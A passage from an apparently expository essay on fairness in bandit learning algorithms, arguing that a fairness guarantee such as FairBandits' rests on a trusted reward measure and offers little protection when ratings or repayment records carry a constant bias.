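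Wider thresholds also do little against a constant bias. With a bias of 0.15 per rating, the total error C is 0.15 times the number of ratings n, so C/n stays at 0.15 however much data arrives. A platform that allowed for errors of this size in both groups' ratings could never separate two groups whose average ratings differ by less than 0.30. In the rating example, it would choose between the groups at random forever, which is fair but makes regret grow in proportion to T.

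### A guarantee that depends on the measure

A defender of the strict rule can reply that its guarantee assumes a trusted measure of merit, and that finding one is a separate task. Given such a measure, the rule ensures that nobody loses out merely because of early bad luck. The reply has some force, because bad measurements mislead other learners too. With the biased ratings in the example, UCB would also come to favour group 1, possibly long before FairBandits did.

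But if a regulator or the public has to approve the reward, the rule loses one of its main advantages over Dwork's, which is that nobody has to supply and defend a separate measure. The regulator would have to decide whether lower repayment by one group reflects merit, injustice or a faulty record, and the methods above give different answers because they rest on different assumptions.

Under this reply, a proof of fairness with δ = 0.05 assures an applicant only that the lender is unlikely to favour someone with a lower expected recorded reward. The proof does not limit the chance that the record is biased, and in the rating example the platform is almost certain to end up favouring the worse group.

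The uniform draw does not depend on how reward is measured. While everyone has the same chance, no applicant has an advantage over a better one, whatever definition of "better" is used. The measure matters only once the lender starts to treat people differently. In Schumann and colleagues' example, a lender who distrusts down payments could therefore keep drawing lots until the final repayments arrive, but this would mean several more years of choosing uniformly at random.
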